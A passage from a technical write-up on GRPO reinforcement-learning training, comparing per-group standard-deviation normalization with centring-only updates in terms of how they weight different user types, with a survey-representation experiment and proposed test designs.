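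*Stratified GRPO* (2025) analyses a similar problem in training agents that search for information. It sorts an agent's attempts into strata and compares normalizing within each stratum with normalizing globally, across all attempts. The global advantage splits into a rescaled within-stratum advantage and an offset, as the pooled advantage for users does. The paper calls comparing attempts across strata an "apples-to-oranges" comparison.

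The argument for separate baselines is stronger for users than for kinds of attempt. The model doesn't choose how lenient its users are, so a difference in mean reward between lenient and strict users doesn't show which response is better. But an agent chooses how to carry out a task, so if one kind of attempt succeeds more often, its higher mean reward is useful information. Normalizing within each kind of attempt removes that information.

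The two problems also need different remedies. Correcting misplaced credit requires comparing rewards with a better baseline, such as the user's own mean. Collecting more of the same biased ratings would not correct it. Addressing unequal influence requires deciding how much each context should count. Choosing the centre-only update is also such a decision, because it gives more influence to users whose rewards differ more between responses.

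### Survey answers with and without the division

One experiment with a language model bears on whether dividing by the standard deviation changes how well the model represents a population. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* uses GlobalOpinionQA, which pairs survey questions with the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. The researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, with only an option's letter. If 60% of that country's respondents chose A, the model should choose A 60% of the time.

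The test error sums the squared differences between the model's share and the respondents' share for each option. On a question that splits people 60–40, a model that always gives the majority answer has an error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Training used 32,372 question-country pairs, and the test used 1,154 pairs from 510 new questions.

The reward for an answer was twice the share of respondents who gave it, minus the fraction of the other responses in the group that gave the same answer. This penalty for repeated answers is meant to stop the model from always choosing the most popular one. On average, a higher group reward means a lower test error. The table shows results after 200 training steps. A model's answers count as nearly unanimous if at least 90% of them agree.

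| Training | Error, groups of 2 | Error, groups of 4 | Nearly unanimous, groups of 2 | Nearly unanimous, groups of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-only | 0.491 | 0.181 | 96.5% | 28.8% |
| With division | 0.508 | 0.207 | 96.1% | 37.8% |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The untrained model had an error of 0.197 and was nearly unanimous on 16.6% of the test pairs. Team-GRPO, the paper's own method, credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward.

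With groups of two, the model learned to ignore minority opinions whether or not training used the division. The penalty for repetition is the same for both responses, so subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it. The rest of the reward favours the more popular answer whenever the two responses differ, and keeping or removing the division can't change that.

When a pair contains both answers, the centred rewards are ±0.02 for a 51–49 question and ±0.8 for a 90–10 question. The division makes them ±1 for both questions, so the context weights differ by a factor of 40. The two training methods still ended with almost the same error. This fits the covariance argument, because the model can learn a separate answer for each question and both methods push each answer in the same direction.

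With groups of four, dividing by the standard deviation can change where training ends. For questions with two options, we can calculate the share of majority answers at which the average update is zero.

| Respondents giving the majority answer | Model, centre-only | Model, with division |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 69% |
| 60% | 80% | 69% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% |

The division preserves which answer has the higher reward in each group but not the size of the difference. The model therefore settles at the same 69% for every majority between 50% and two-thirds. Compared with training without the division, it overstates very narrow majorities more and moderate ones less. An average over many questions can hide both effects.

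The measured errors for groups of four differ by 0.026. Runs that differed only in their random seed could be up to 0.042 apart, so the experiment does not establish that the division made the model less representative. It also averages its results over all the countries, so we can't tell whether the model moved towards some populations and away from others. Its rewards came from published survey shares, so it did not involve users who rate differently.

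### A test that would separate weight from speed

Bay and Yearick suggest, as the natural next test, full language-model runs at several group sizes that record silent groups and how the gradient is distributed over difficulty levels. Recording user types as well would show whether some types of user influence the model more than others. The Meta experiment by Li and colleagues is a good template because it changed only the division, but they report overall win rates and not results for each type of user.

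A developer could begin without training anything, by sampling groups from one version of the model for a fixed set of prompts and users. They would use the same responses and rewards to calculate three updates, one with per-group division, one with centring only and one with batch scaling, and rescale them to the same length. They would then estimate the gradient of each user type's expected reward from separate groups. The dot product of an update and a type's gradient predicts how much a small step would help or hurt that type. Batch scaling divides the whole batch by one number, so its rescaled update should exactly match the centring-only update, and any difference would be a bug.

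Full training runs would show whether the predicted differences last. After the first update the models differ, so the methods can no longer share responses, but they can start from the same model and use the same users and prompts in the same order. Each method needs its own tuned learning rate. The developer should also compare models that have moved equally far from the starting model, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* does in part of its analysis, so that a method doesn't appear to favour a type of user only because it trains faster.

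Batch scaling helps separate the effect of weighting from the effect of step size in these runs, because it changes only the step size from batch to batch. Each batch in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* has 384 lists, so a single group's effect on the batch's standard deviation is only of order 1/384. If per-group division helps one type of user more than batch scaling does at the same distance from the starting model, step size is unlikely to be the reason.

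Simulated users would let the developer control what each type wants and whether the model can see a user's type. At least one type should have a much smaller spread than another. The covariance argument predicts these effects of the division:

| | Types want the same responses | Types want different responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the type | Different speed | Mostly different speed |
| Model does not see the type | Different speed | Shift towards the type with the smaller spread |

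Running the test with groups of 8 and 64 would allow a more specific prediction for 0/1 rewards. Any shift under per-group division should be larger with groups of 64, while group size should make no systematic difference under centring. A badly chosen learning rate would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

The results should include each user type's success rate, not just the average or the gap between the best- and worst-served types. That gap varied more between two nearly equivalent P-GRPO runs than between P-GRPO and GRPO, so the comparison needs several random seeds. The developer should measure success with new reactions from the simulated users rather than with the reward model used in training, because a type whose predicted rewards are mostly noise could do worse under per-group division despite its greater weight.
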